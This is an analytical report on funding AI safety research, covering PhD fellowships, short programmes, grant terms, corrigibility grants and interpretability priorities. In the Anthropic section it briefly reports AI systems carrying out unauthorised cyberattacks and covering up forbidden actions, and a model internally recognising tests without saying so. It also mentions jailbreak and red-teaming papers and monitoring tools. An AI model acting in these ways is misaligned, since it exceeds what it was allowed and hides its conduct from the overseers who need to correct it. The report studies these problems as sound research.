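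Coefficient only wants to fund students when its money would make a difference. A student qualifies if they can't find enough funding, or if the funding they have restricts their research or requires them to teach. Coefficient may also change the amount or length of a grant if the student's enrolment changes. For a funder that needs to move quickly, this seems better than a yearly competition, though it lacks the community of fellows that Open Philanthropy tried to build.

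### Can a PhD train research leaders in time?

Adam Gleave, a fellow in the 2022 class, has made the fullest case for PhDs in AI safety. His case is based on a shortage of research leads, people who can come up with a research agenda, judge which ideas deserve attention and decide what to do when results come in.

Gleave thinks this skill comes from seeing many ideas succeed or fail. Testing one idea can take six months, so a researcher working alone might test ten in five years. A good supervisor can often tell within a meeting that an idea won't work, and explain why. A student who has 40 meetings a year hears 200 such judgements in five years. PhD students also choose much of their own work, whereas research engineers at companies and nonprofits mostly carry out other people's ideas. The students have time to try two or more ambitious agendas, and they keep their income if the first one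 fails.

Critics reply that many students don't get this kind of supervision. A professor with a large group may know little about a student's subject, and some labs care more about publishing than about whether the results are true. Gleave accepts much of this, and adds that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety. But Gleave thinks working alone is usually worse, because an independent researcher may have no mentor at all. Someone who can join an excellent research team has a stronger reason to skip the PhD. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has no graduate degree.

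Time is the harder problem. Gleave says the training takes around five years, and concedes that it looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. If transformative AI is ten years away, a graduate would have about five years to use the skill. Forecasts have since moved earlier. A student who starts in September 2027 would be in the fourth year of the PhD in November 2030, the current Metaculus median.

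Even the ten-year version needs care, because "probably within ten years" includes some chance of the next two or three. On the constant-rate assumption, a PhD during which a student produced nothing useful for five years would have to make them 1.4 times as productive afterwards to be worth the delay at a ten-year median, and 3.2 times at a three-year median. A 1.4-fold increase is easy to believe. A threefold increase is possible, since a few researchers produce much of the best work, but a funder couldn't expect it from a typical student.

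### What early fellows produced, and when

PhD students do research while they learn, so five years of study are not five years of lost work. If students do half as much useful research during the PhD as they would have done elsewhere, the gain they need at a three-year median falls from 3.2 times to 2.1 times. At a ten-year median, it is 1.2 times.

The class of 2022 offers some evidence of how early in a PhD fellows produce research. Cynthia Chen had not yet started at ETH Zurich in April 2022, but by July 2023 had co-written *Open problems and fundamental limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a paper on the weaknesses of a standard way to train AI models using people's judgements. Two other Buterin fellows, Stephen Casper of MIT and Usman Anwar of Cambridge, were also co-authors. Casper had published a paper a month earlier on red teaming (attacking a model to find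 its faults), and that November contributed to another on prompts that get past a model's safeguards by giving it a persona.

Zhijing Jin was already a PhD student when the fellowship began. Jin presented a paper on language models and human moral judgement at a leading conference in 2022. Two more papers followed in 2024, one about whether AI agents that share resources cooperate. Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and the Future of Life Institute lists at least seven papers from Jin's lab in 2025, most with someone else as first author. Supporters of PhDs hope that fellows will become supervisors and train others, which took about three years in Jin's case. A student just starting a PhD in 2022 would have needed longer.

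Collin Burns is another Open Phil fellow who succeeded early. Burns was an incoming PhD student at Berkeley in April 2021. In the second year of the program, Burns was the lead author of a well-known paper on identifying what a language model internally represents as true.

These examples are the successes, and FLI's list is patchy. It shows no papers for four of the eight fellows in the 2022 class, though they may well have published. It also includes a 2023 survey co-written by Yawen Duan, who became a fellow only in 2026. The funders also chose people who already had research experience. Chen and another 2022 fellow, Erik Jenner, had both worked at a Berkeley centre for AI safety research before starting their PhDs. A funder that wants papers in the first year can probably get them by choosing such people, but it shouldn't expect the same from someone new to research.

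Open Philanthropy could find out whether its fellowship money changed anyone's research by comparing the fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed out. Over 1,100 people applied to its first four classes, and many of them will have finished their PhDs by now.

### Who is locked in?

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that a PhD doesn't commit anyone for six years, because students can leave if they find something more useful to do. Applying takes from a few days to a few weeks, with fees of around $80 per university, and applicants can wait until the following September to decide whether to start.

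The same post warns that leaving a PhD early may upset the supervisor, with bad effects for the safety community. A professor who loses two safety students to AI companies may hesitate to take a third. Students may also stay too long, because quitting feels like failure even when it is the right choice. FLI's pledge also makes it much less attractive to leave for an AI company, the most obvious exit for a machine learning student. The pledge suits FLI's purpose of keeping researchers free from financial conflicts of interest, but a funder that values safety work inside AI companies would want to drop it.

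The funder is less free than the student. It can't stop paying in year three just because the student's topic has gone out of date, unless it reserved that right at the start. The Cooperative AI Foundation partly reserved it by renewing support each year as long as the student still works on cooperative AI, though the exact project can change. A student can accept that condition without much fear because it depends on the subject rather than recent results.

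If a student leaves after two years, a funder that pays annually keeps the money for the other three. A five-year promise may therefore cost much less than five years of funding, although the funder has to hold the money in reserve.

### Computing power and contact with AI companies

A PhD can also limit students' access to the systems they want to make safe. University labs have much less computing power than AI companies, and students usually can't examine the internals of the best commercial models. This matters more if timelines are short, because transformative AI would then probably resemble today's largest models. Companies can use a good safety method directly, while many academic papers never reach anyone who could act on them.

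Students can do some research without much computing, such as building tests for dangerous behaviour, looking for ways around a model's safeguards, working on theory, or studying the internals of smaller models. A fellowship at a company doesn't guarantee access to its internal systems. OpenAI, for example, gives its safety fellows credits to use its models, but no such access.

Funders could close part of the gap by paying for more computing. FLI's research fund is $10,000 for the whole PhD, less than Anthropic provides per fellow for one month of computing. An extra $2,000 a month for computing would add $120,000 to a five-year fellowship, raising its cost, excluding tuition, by more than half. It therefore makes sense only for students whose experiments need it.

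### Fit against timelines

Some career advisers argue that whether a PhD suits the student matters more than when AI arrives. Forecasts cover a wide range of dates, so moving the median by a year or two changes the value of a PhD only moderately. Having a good supervisor rather than a neglectful one, or enjoying open-ended work rather than becoming depressed by it, can change that value much more. PhD students have a reputation for poor mental health, and many would be happier in a more structured job.

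This is good advice for an individual, but it doesn't show that timelines can be ignored. If timelines get shorter, a PhD has to suit someone better before it beats the alternatives, so fewer people should do one. A funder choosing a class can raise its standard and take five people where it once took ten.

For some people, the alternatives to a PhD are also worse than they sound. A PhD offers similar freedom to a string of six-month grants, with much more stability. A commenter on the 2024 post points out that studying in the United States is one of the easiest ways for a foreigner to get long-term permission to work there. Government agencies care more about degrees than AI start-ups do, and becoming a professor normally requires a PhD.

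### Shorter research programmes

The main alternatives to a PhD last three to five months. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) gives the current terms for MATS, the largest. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) describes Anthropic's cohorts, and *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (Help Net Security) gives the dates for OpenAI's fellowship.

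| Programme | Length | Pay and computing | Supervision | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional 6 to 12 more months | $1,250 a week and housing support, plus $2,000 a week for computing | A mentor, often from a major AI lab | Over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, by MATS's count |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Anthropic researchers | Fellows should produce publishable work |
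| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | A monthly stipend, plus computing support | Mentors | A paper, benchmark or dataset due by the end, in February 2027 |
| Buterin PhD fellowship | 5 years | $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 in total for research | A university supervisor | Papers within about a year for some fellows |

The short programmes get people into research sooner, but those at MATS and OpenAI still start about 19 weeks after applications close. MATS closed applications on 6 September for a cohort that starts on 19 January, and OpenAI closed its call on 3 May for a start on 14 September.

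A Buterin fellowship costs $210,000 before tuition. The same money would cover stipends and computing for about five people for 12 weeks at MATS, or fewer than two Anthropic fellowships, not counting mentors, staff and housing. The PhD student costs the least per month of the three. An Anthropic fellow's pay would come to about $200,000 over a full year, five times the PhD stipend. The short programmes are better for a funder that wants to find out quickly whether people are good at research, but a funder that already knows a good student gets far more research time for its money from a PhD.

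MATS's record is impressive, but we can't tell from it how much of the success comes from the training. Larkin cites an estimate that selective full-time programmes accept 3% to 10% of applicants and that Anthropic accepts about 1.6%. Applicants selected this strictly would often have found work in the field anyway. Those who are rejected may have a better chance of getting a PhD place. One commenter on the 2024 post said Britain's main AI doctoral training centres accept around 10% of applicants.

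Many researchers do both a short programme and a PhD. At least three of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 14 new fellows have been at MATS. A short programme lets students try research and get a recommendation letter, and it lets funders see some of their work before committing to years of support.

MATS now also offers a middle option, a residency of 6 to 24 months for people who want to pursue their own long-term safety agenda. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with no preset limit on computing. It gives an experienced researcher much of the independence of a PhD without the admissions calendar or the low pay. But it takes at most 30 people a year, and someone who still needs weekly guidance would probably learn more from a good supervisor.

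### Funding part of a PhD

A funder can make a shorter commitment by supporting students who are already partway through a PhD. Gleave was in the fifth year of a PhD when Open Philanthropy announced the 2022 class, and several others in that class had also started their degrees.

A two-year grant to a current student would cost $80,000 in stipend at FLI's rate, plus any tuition. The student would not have to wait for admission, and the funder could read the student's papers before deciding. If the median estimate for transformative AI is three years away, the student has a 63% chance of completing the two years before it arrives, compared with 27% for someone who applies this winter and needs five years to finish. The grant would most help students who now teach for their income or work on whatever their supervisor's grant pays for, as long as the supervisor agrees to the new topic.

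Funding students partway through a PhD wouldn't bring new people into PhDs, and someone else would have to pay for the first years, as universities and governments often do. A five-year award makes most sense in exceptional cases, such as a strong applicant who has a good supervisor but no other funding, or one whose only offer would tie them to unrelated research. Coefficient's rolling programme can already make both five-year awards and grants to students partway through. A third-year student who applied today could have an answer by mid-January.

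## Which research agendas can start and survive under these terms?

A PhD student with several years of funding has time to recover from a failed idea, but a team on a one-year grant may have to apply for more money in month seven. That difference could affect what people choose to study. A research agenda is a connected programme of questions and methods that outlasts a single project. It has to survive several funding decisions, which some agendas do much more easily than others.

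### What four kinds of work need

Agendas differ in how soon they produce something outsiders can see and in how much they depend on keeping the same team. Some also need expensive computing or equipment, or people with rare training. The table compares four kinds of work. Its entries are rough judgements, and individual projects vary a lot.

| Kind of work | First visible result | Stable team | Computing and equipment | Rare training |
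|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations and replications | Days to months | Helpful, but one person can finish a study | A few hundred dollars for small studies, far more for the largest models | Usually not, except for tests on subjects such as biological weapons |
| Interpretability | Weeks for one finding, years for a full account of a model | Important for shared tools and methods | Moderate to high, plus access to a model's internals | Some, though newcomers can start on small models |
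| Alignment theory | Months to years, or never | Very important, though the team can be tiny | Traditionally almost none, now rising as theorists use AI | Yes |
| A new academic field | One to three years | Essential, but universities provide much of it | Depends on the discipline | Yes, often in two subjects at once |

Evaluations and replications suit short grants best. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and a replication repeats someone else's experiment. A researcher can finish one, publish it and apply for another grant. BlueDot's early grants often paid for such studies. Short grants work less well for an organisation that tests every major model for years, because it needs experienced staff and the trust of AI companies.

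Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can start almost as cheaply. Neuronpedia's first grant was $2,500. A group trying to explain one behaviour may have a result within weeks, while one trying to explain a whole model could work for years without knowing how close it was. Both can build useful tools along the way and show them to funders when they ask for more money.

Alignment theory uses mathematics or philosophy to work out what would make an AI system safe, and why. It can be cheap because the main cost is usually a few salaries. But a theorist may spend a year ruling out two promising definitions, and only a specialist would recognise that as progress, so theory needs patient funders more than it needs large grants.

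A new academic field needs people who can connect an existing discipline to alignment. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, has tried to start this work in several disciplines at once. A one- or two-year grant is long enough for a first paper, but a field also needs professors who keep choosing the subject and students who follow them. Because professors have job security, an academic agenda can slow down for a year and recover, whereas a nonprofit that misses a renewal may close.

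### A theoretical subject on small grants

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to keep people in charge of it, for example by pointing out its own flaws and accepting correction. Few people work on it directly. In its launch announcement, the Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) offered at least $200,000 that year, about half in grants and half in prizes for finished work. Lightcone Infrastructure houses the fund, and the alignment researcher Max Harms manages it as a volunteer. Harms expected typical grants of $5,000 to $35,000. Grantees had to start work in 2026 but could deliver results in 2027.

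More than 100 people and groups applied to the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round, which closed on 23 August. The fund gave eight of them a total of $132,000. The largest grant, $35,000, pays Ian Kahn to build a test of corrigible behaviour and to train models with corrigibility as their only goal. Other grants support computer games about correcting an AI and a physician's $1,500 pilot study of cases where an AI overrides someone's decision for their own good.

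Only one of the eight grants is mainly for formal theory. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu received $20,000 to spend eight weeks trying to define corrigibility mathematically. They also want to prove that a corrigible system would have other desirable properties, such as letting people shut it down, and to check the proofs with software called Lean. Harms isn't sure they can make progress. Eight weeks is very little time for a problem that has been open for over a decade, but it may be enough for them to find out whether they want to continue.

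The grants can start work on a neglected subject, but they are too small to keep it going. Harms hopes that larger funders will take over, and says that one grantee, the independent researcher Florian Dietz, depends on grants like these. The $20,000 for Rubi Hudson's new research group is partly a signal to those larger funders.

Prizes are the fund's other way to support longer work. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports that the fund had awarded $75,000 to about two dozen researchers by September and hoped to award more than $60,000 in December. Hudson won $14,000 for a paper on designing goals that let people change them later. A prize avoids much of the difficulty of judging theory in advance, because the funder can read the finished paper. The researcher also has no milestones to meet and can take as long as the problem requires.

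However, the researcher still has to pay the rent in the meantime. Someone who spends six months on a paper with a one-in-four chance of winning $14,000 can expect $3,500 on average, or less than $600 a month. This might persuade a professor to write up an idea, but it can't support an independent researcher. Harms would like investors to pay researchers in advance in return for a share of any later prize, which would move the risk to someone who can afford it. The investors would have to trust that the fund will still exist, and Harms doesn't guarantee that it will.

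Harms describes corrigibility research as still at a very early stage, even after an earlier prize contest on the topic. The AI Alignment Awards invited work on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a different goal from the one its designers intended. It received 118 submissions and gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The contest may have helped some people get started, but a single payment gave them no way to continue.

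### How the terms could change the subject

A grant's terms might change who applies, and therefore which research gets done. Many of Harms's grantees are new to AI safety, including an undergraduate and the founder of a robotics company. Experienced researchers with salaries may not bother to apply for $25,000, but the fund also set out to attract newcomers, which could explain the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to offer three-year grants on the same subject and see who applied. Myers and Tham's similar claim about professors is also only an inference.

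There is better evidence that the terms affect how much people ask for. The Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* gives a median request of $25,000, and 21 applicants asked for amounts close to the suggested ceiling of $35,000. Only about six went above the ceiling, all asking for at least $50,000. Some of the 21 probably trimmed a larger plan to fit, though others may have padded a smaller one.

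The terms may also affect what people propose to study. Although the fund had invited theory, almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical definition of corrigibility. Many applicants wanted to show that current models can behave incorrigibly, which Harms considers easy and not very interesting. Even Ben Saudek, who had spent the summer writing theoretical essays on the subject, asked for $3,000 to train a model, which surprised Harms.

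Short grants could explain the lack of theory, because an experiment has a clear budget and an obvious end. But few people are trained to do the theory, and the fund had warned that it was unlikely to support theory that seemed too esoteric or didn't apply to current machine learning. Some applicants also relied on AI to write their proposals, and Harms found that these often emphasised the number of experiments instead of any insight. The lack of theory was observed in one round, and it is only a plausible guess that grant length contributed to it.

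Some funders explicitly ask for narrow projects. The AI Safety Fund, whose supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, will spend its remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks, according to Granted AI. Someone with a ten-year agenda could seek funding for only a small piece of that agenda.

Renewals may favour the same kinds of work. The best evidence comes from American biomedicine, where the NIH was less likely to renew riskier grants. AI safety funders haven't published records that would allow a similar test. They probably have the same bias, since a researcher who works on evaluations can usually show a new dataset after seven months, while a theorist may only be able to explain why an idea failed.

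Finally, the terms affect who will take the job. When funding gaps hit biomedical labs, some staff left research, but those gaps interrupted grants that usually lasted several years. We have less evidence about people who turn down short grants in AI safety. The financial difference is large, as $35,000 would cover only about nine weeks at the rate Anthropic pays its safety fellows. Harms worries that the most promising grantees will go to work at Anthropic. If they do, the loss will probably hurt theory more than evaluations, because someone new can take over a half-finished test more easily than a half-formed idea.

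### The 2026 exchange about ambition

In May 2026 Dan Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that hadn't worked out, or hadn't yet. He also complained, almost as an aside, that jobs and funding discourage such research, and most of the replies were about that complaint.

Buck Shlegeris agreed about jobs, because AI companies push their staff towards whatever problems matter to the company at the time, but he didn't agree about funding. He was glad the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical work, but couldn't think of an ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more. He also thought readers of LessWrong, where they were writing, were too easily impressed by new ambitious ideas.

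Braun replied by distinguishing people who give up money and recognition to do valuable research from people who try to solve fundamental problems. The two groups overlap, but someone can make a financial sacrifice to do ordinary work. Braun's examples of worthwhile ambitious research included deep learning theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Shlegeris wasn't excited by either. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which research is valuable, and better grant terms wouldn't settle it.

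They also discussed Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI. Shlegeris was glad that Byrnes was doing this work and pointed out that someone was funding it. Braun accepted that ambitious researchers can get funding, but guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. If that is roughly right, the larger bias against ambitious work comes from salaries, and a nonprofit funder can do little about it. Braun was less sure that founding a less ambitious nonprofit would also pay better.

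Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger guarantees of safety. All of it went to people who were trying to reduce the risk from misaligned AI and knew the field's literature well. The $40 million is about a ninth of Coefficient's 2025 total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, though the periods don't match exactly. It can't have included the much larger grant to Resolution, which came that summer.

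Nadeau's figure makes it hard to argue that funders refuse to pay for ambitious theory. But as Nadeau said, the figure doesn't settle how much funders discourage such work. A funder can spend $40 million on established theorists and still make it very hard for an unknown theorist to get a first grant. Nadeau also said that Coefficient wanted to spend more on ambitious work.

Other commenters thought the main difficulty was judging the proposals. Adam Shai said that funding for ambitious research exists but that funders set a higher bar for it, which seemed reasonable to him because such research is harder to do well. A commenter called yams suspected that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate these proposals, and that they tend to have strong opinions and their own research to do. yams was 80% confident of this, but had never been present for a funding decision on research outside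 the mainstream.

If an unusual theory takes a specialist several days to understand, a reviewer with ten minutes has to rely on the applicant's reputation. Coefficient could decide on Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days partly because Tsimerman already had a Fields Medal. A fast process could therefore favor famous theorists over obscure ones, though nobody in the exchange tested this. Braun suggested consulting specialists more often as a partial remedy, and said the leading interpretability researchers could assess far more funding proposals than grantmakers send them.

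Ambition can also harm the research. Richard Ngo argued that it often stops people from following an interesting result they don't yet know how to scale up. He would rather encourage creative and beautiful work. Jacob Pfau pointed out that the typical safety researcher is probably new to the field and may be new to research. Such people learn faster from narrow projects with quick feedback. Braun agreed, especially about beginners, as long as they remember why they are doing narrow work.

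Pfau's point is a good reason to give newcomers small, quick grants, but not to give experienced researchers the same terms. A funder that offers everyone six months may treat the two groups alike by accident. One commenter, Lorxus, observed that kind words from Braun wouldn't help anyone pay rent.

### Can AI fit a long agenda into a short window?

The comparison so far assumes that theoretical research is slow. Resolution thinks this is changing, because the best AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical questions. If AI can do in weeks what used to take a theorist a year, a funder with short timelines can support an ambitious agenda that still finishes in time.

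Resolution gives two main reasons to start with theory. First, theorists have more ways to check whether an answer is right than researchers who try to raise test scores, since a model can score higher without becoming safer. Second, theory has been moving at the speed of universities and small nonprofits, while AI companies have far more resources and get quicker feedback. Resolution wants to bring leading researchers from several areas together in one place and give them enough computing power for both AI reasoning and medium-sized experiments. It would also count evidence that alignment is very hard as a useful result.

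Resolution was about a month old when it announced its grant in July, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Coefficient is therefore mostly betting on the nonprofit's people and argument, though Resolution had merged with the older group Timaeus.

The first part of the argument now has strong support. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The Xena Project reported the following month that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A success rate of roughly 9% is very useful if the results are easy to check, because a researcher can discard the failures and keep the proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed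 open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

How much this helps depends on how much of the agenda AI can speed up. Suppose an agenda would take people five years. Under the earlier model's three-year median for transformative AI, it has a 31% chance of finishing in time. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster, the agenda takes 2.3 years and the chance rises to 59%. If AI speeds up only 20% of the work by that much, the agenda still takes 4.1 years and the chance is 39%.

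The same AI systems may also help companies build transformative AI sooner. If the median timeline falls from three years to two, the 2.3-year agenda has a 45% chance of finishing in time instead of 59%. That is still better than 31%, so the argument for ambitious theory holds in this example, but the gain is about half as large.

A large share of alignment work may be hard to speed up with proof-writing AI, because many alignment questions lack the precise statement that open problems in mathematics usually have. In the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round, Harms found that most applicants clearly didn't understand corrigibility, and even specialists in Harms's own research group seem confused about the basics. Some people think it means obeying commands or shutting down when asked, while Harms means a much broader disposition. An AI system could quickly and correctly prove a theorem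 about obedience without helping us understand corrigibility.

A correct theorem about corrigibility would also have to apply to real models, which are billions of numbers produced by training, not tidy mathematical agents. Harms thinks formal mathematics is extremely valuable for testing intuitions but has a limited role in building today's AI. Resolution plans to run experiments alongside the theory, which should help show whether the theory's assumptions hold. Wang and Liu's eight-week project could be an early, cheap test of how far a small team can get with a vague concept.

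AI may eventually help decide which questions are worth asking, and Harms's grant round offers a little evidence about this. Harms had Anthropic's model Claude assess 93 applications. Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an application was promising in 21% of cases, and on further thought Harms came round to Claude's view in most of these. However, most applications were weak, so rejecting all of them would have matched Harms's first opinions more often than Claude did. Claude was also impressed when applicants' code worked as described, but Harms was worried about shallow ideas.

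For now, a funder could set the length of a theory grant according to what is likely to slow the work. If a team has precise conjectures and needs proofs, AI could make a one-year grant surprisingly productive. If the team is still looking for the right definition, extra computing power may help much less than another year of salaries.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

Grant terms aren't the only reason research teams turn towards quick results. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't depend on grants, and it has long wanted to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

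Jack Lindsey gives several reasons. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult, and the company needs help with problems it has now. Claude and other AI systems have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. If written reasoning did become less useful, it would be harder to supervise AI that does alignment research, except where a computer can check the result.

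The team also has new methods that work sooner. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

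Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, with experiments to measure its progress. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's earlier work on whether Claude knew it was being tested as one influence on this decision.

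These changes support Shlegeris's view more than Braun's. Two well-funded teams had years to pursue the ambitious agenda and decided that other work was more useful. Their employers do have reason to want quick results, since they keep releasing models that need checking. But even a team with a ten-year grant might have made the same choice if it expected transformative AI within a few years, or if the new methods simply worked better.

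The teams may also have given up too early. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron. The last layer of one early image model seemed almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this view a working hypothesis and now thinks the outlook for full understanding may be far better than feared.

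An independent funder could keep that possibility open fairly cheaply. Five researchers at $200,000 a year each would cost $3 million over three years, excluding any large computing bills. That is 0.3% of what Coefficient expects to give for AI safety in 2026. The researchers could use models whose weights anyone can download. The work would probably need all three years, because a team that had to justify itself after nine months would have good reason to build another monitoring tool, which AI companies already pay people to do.
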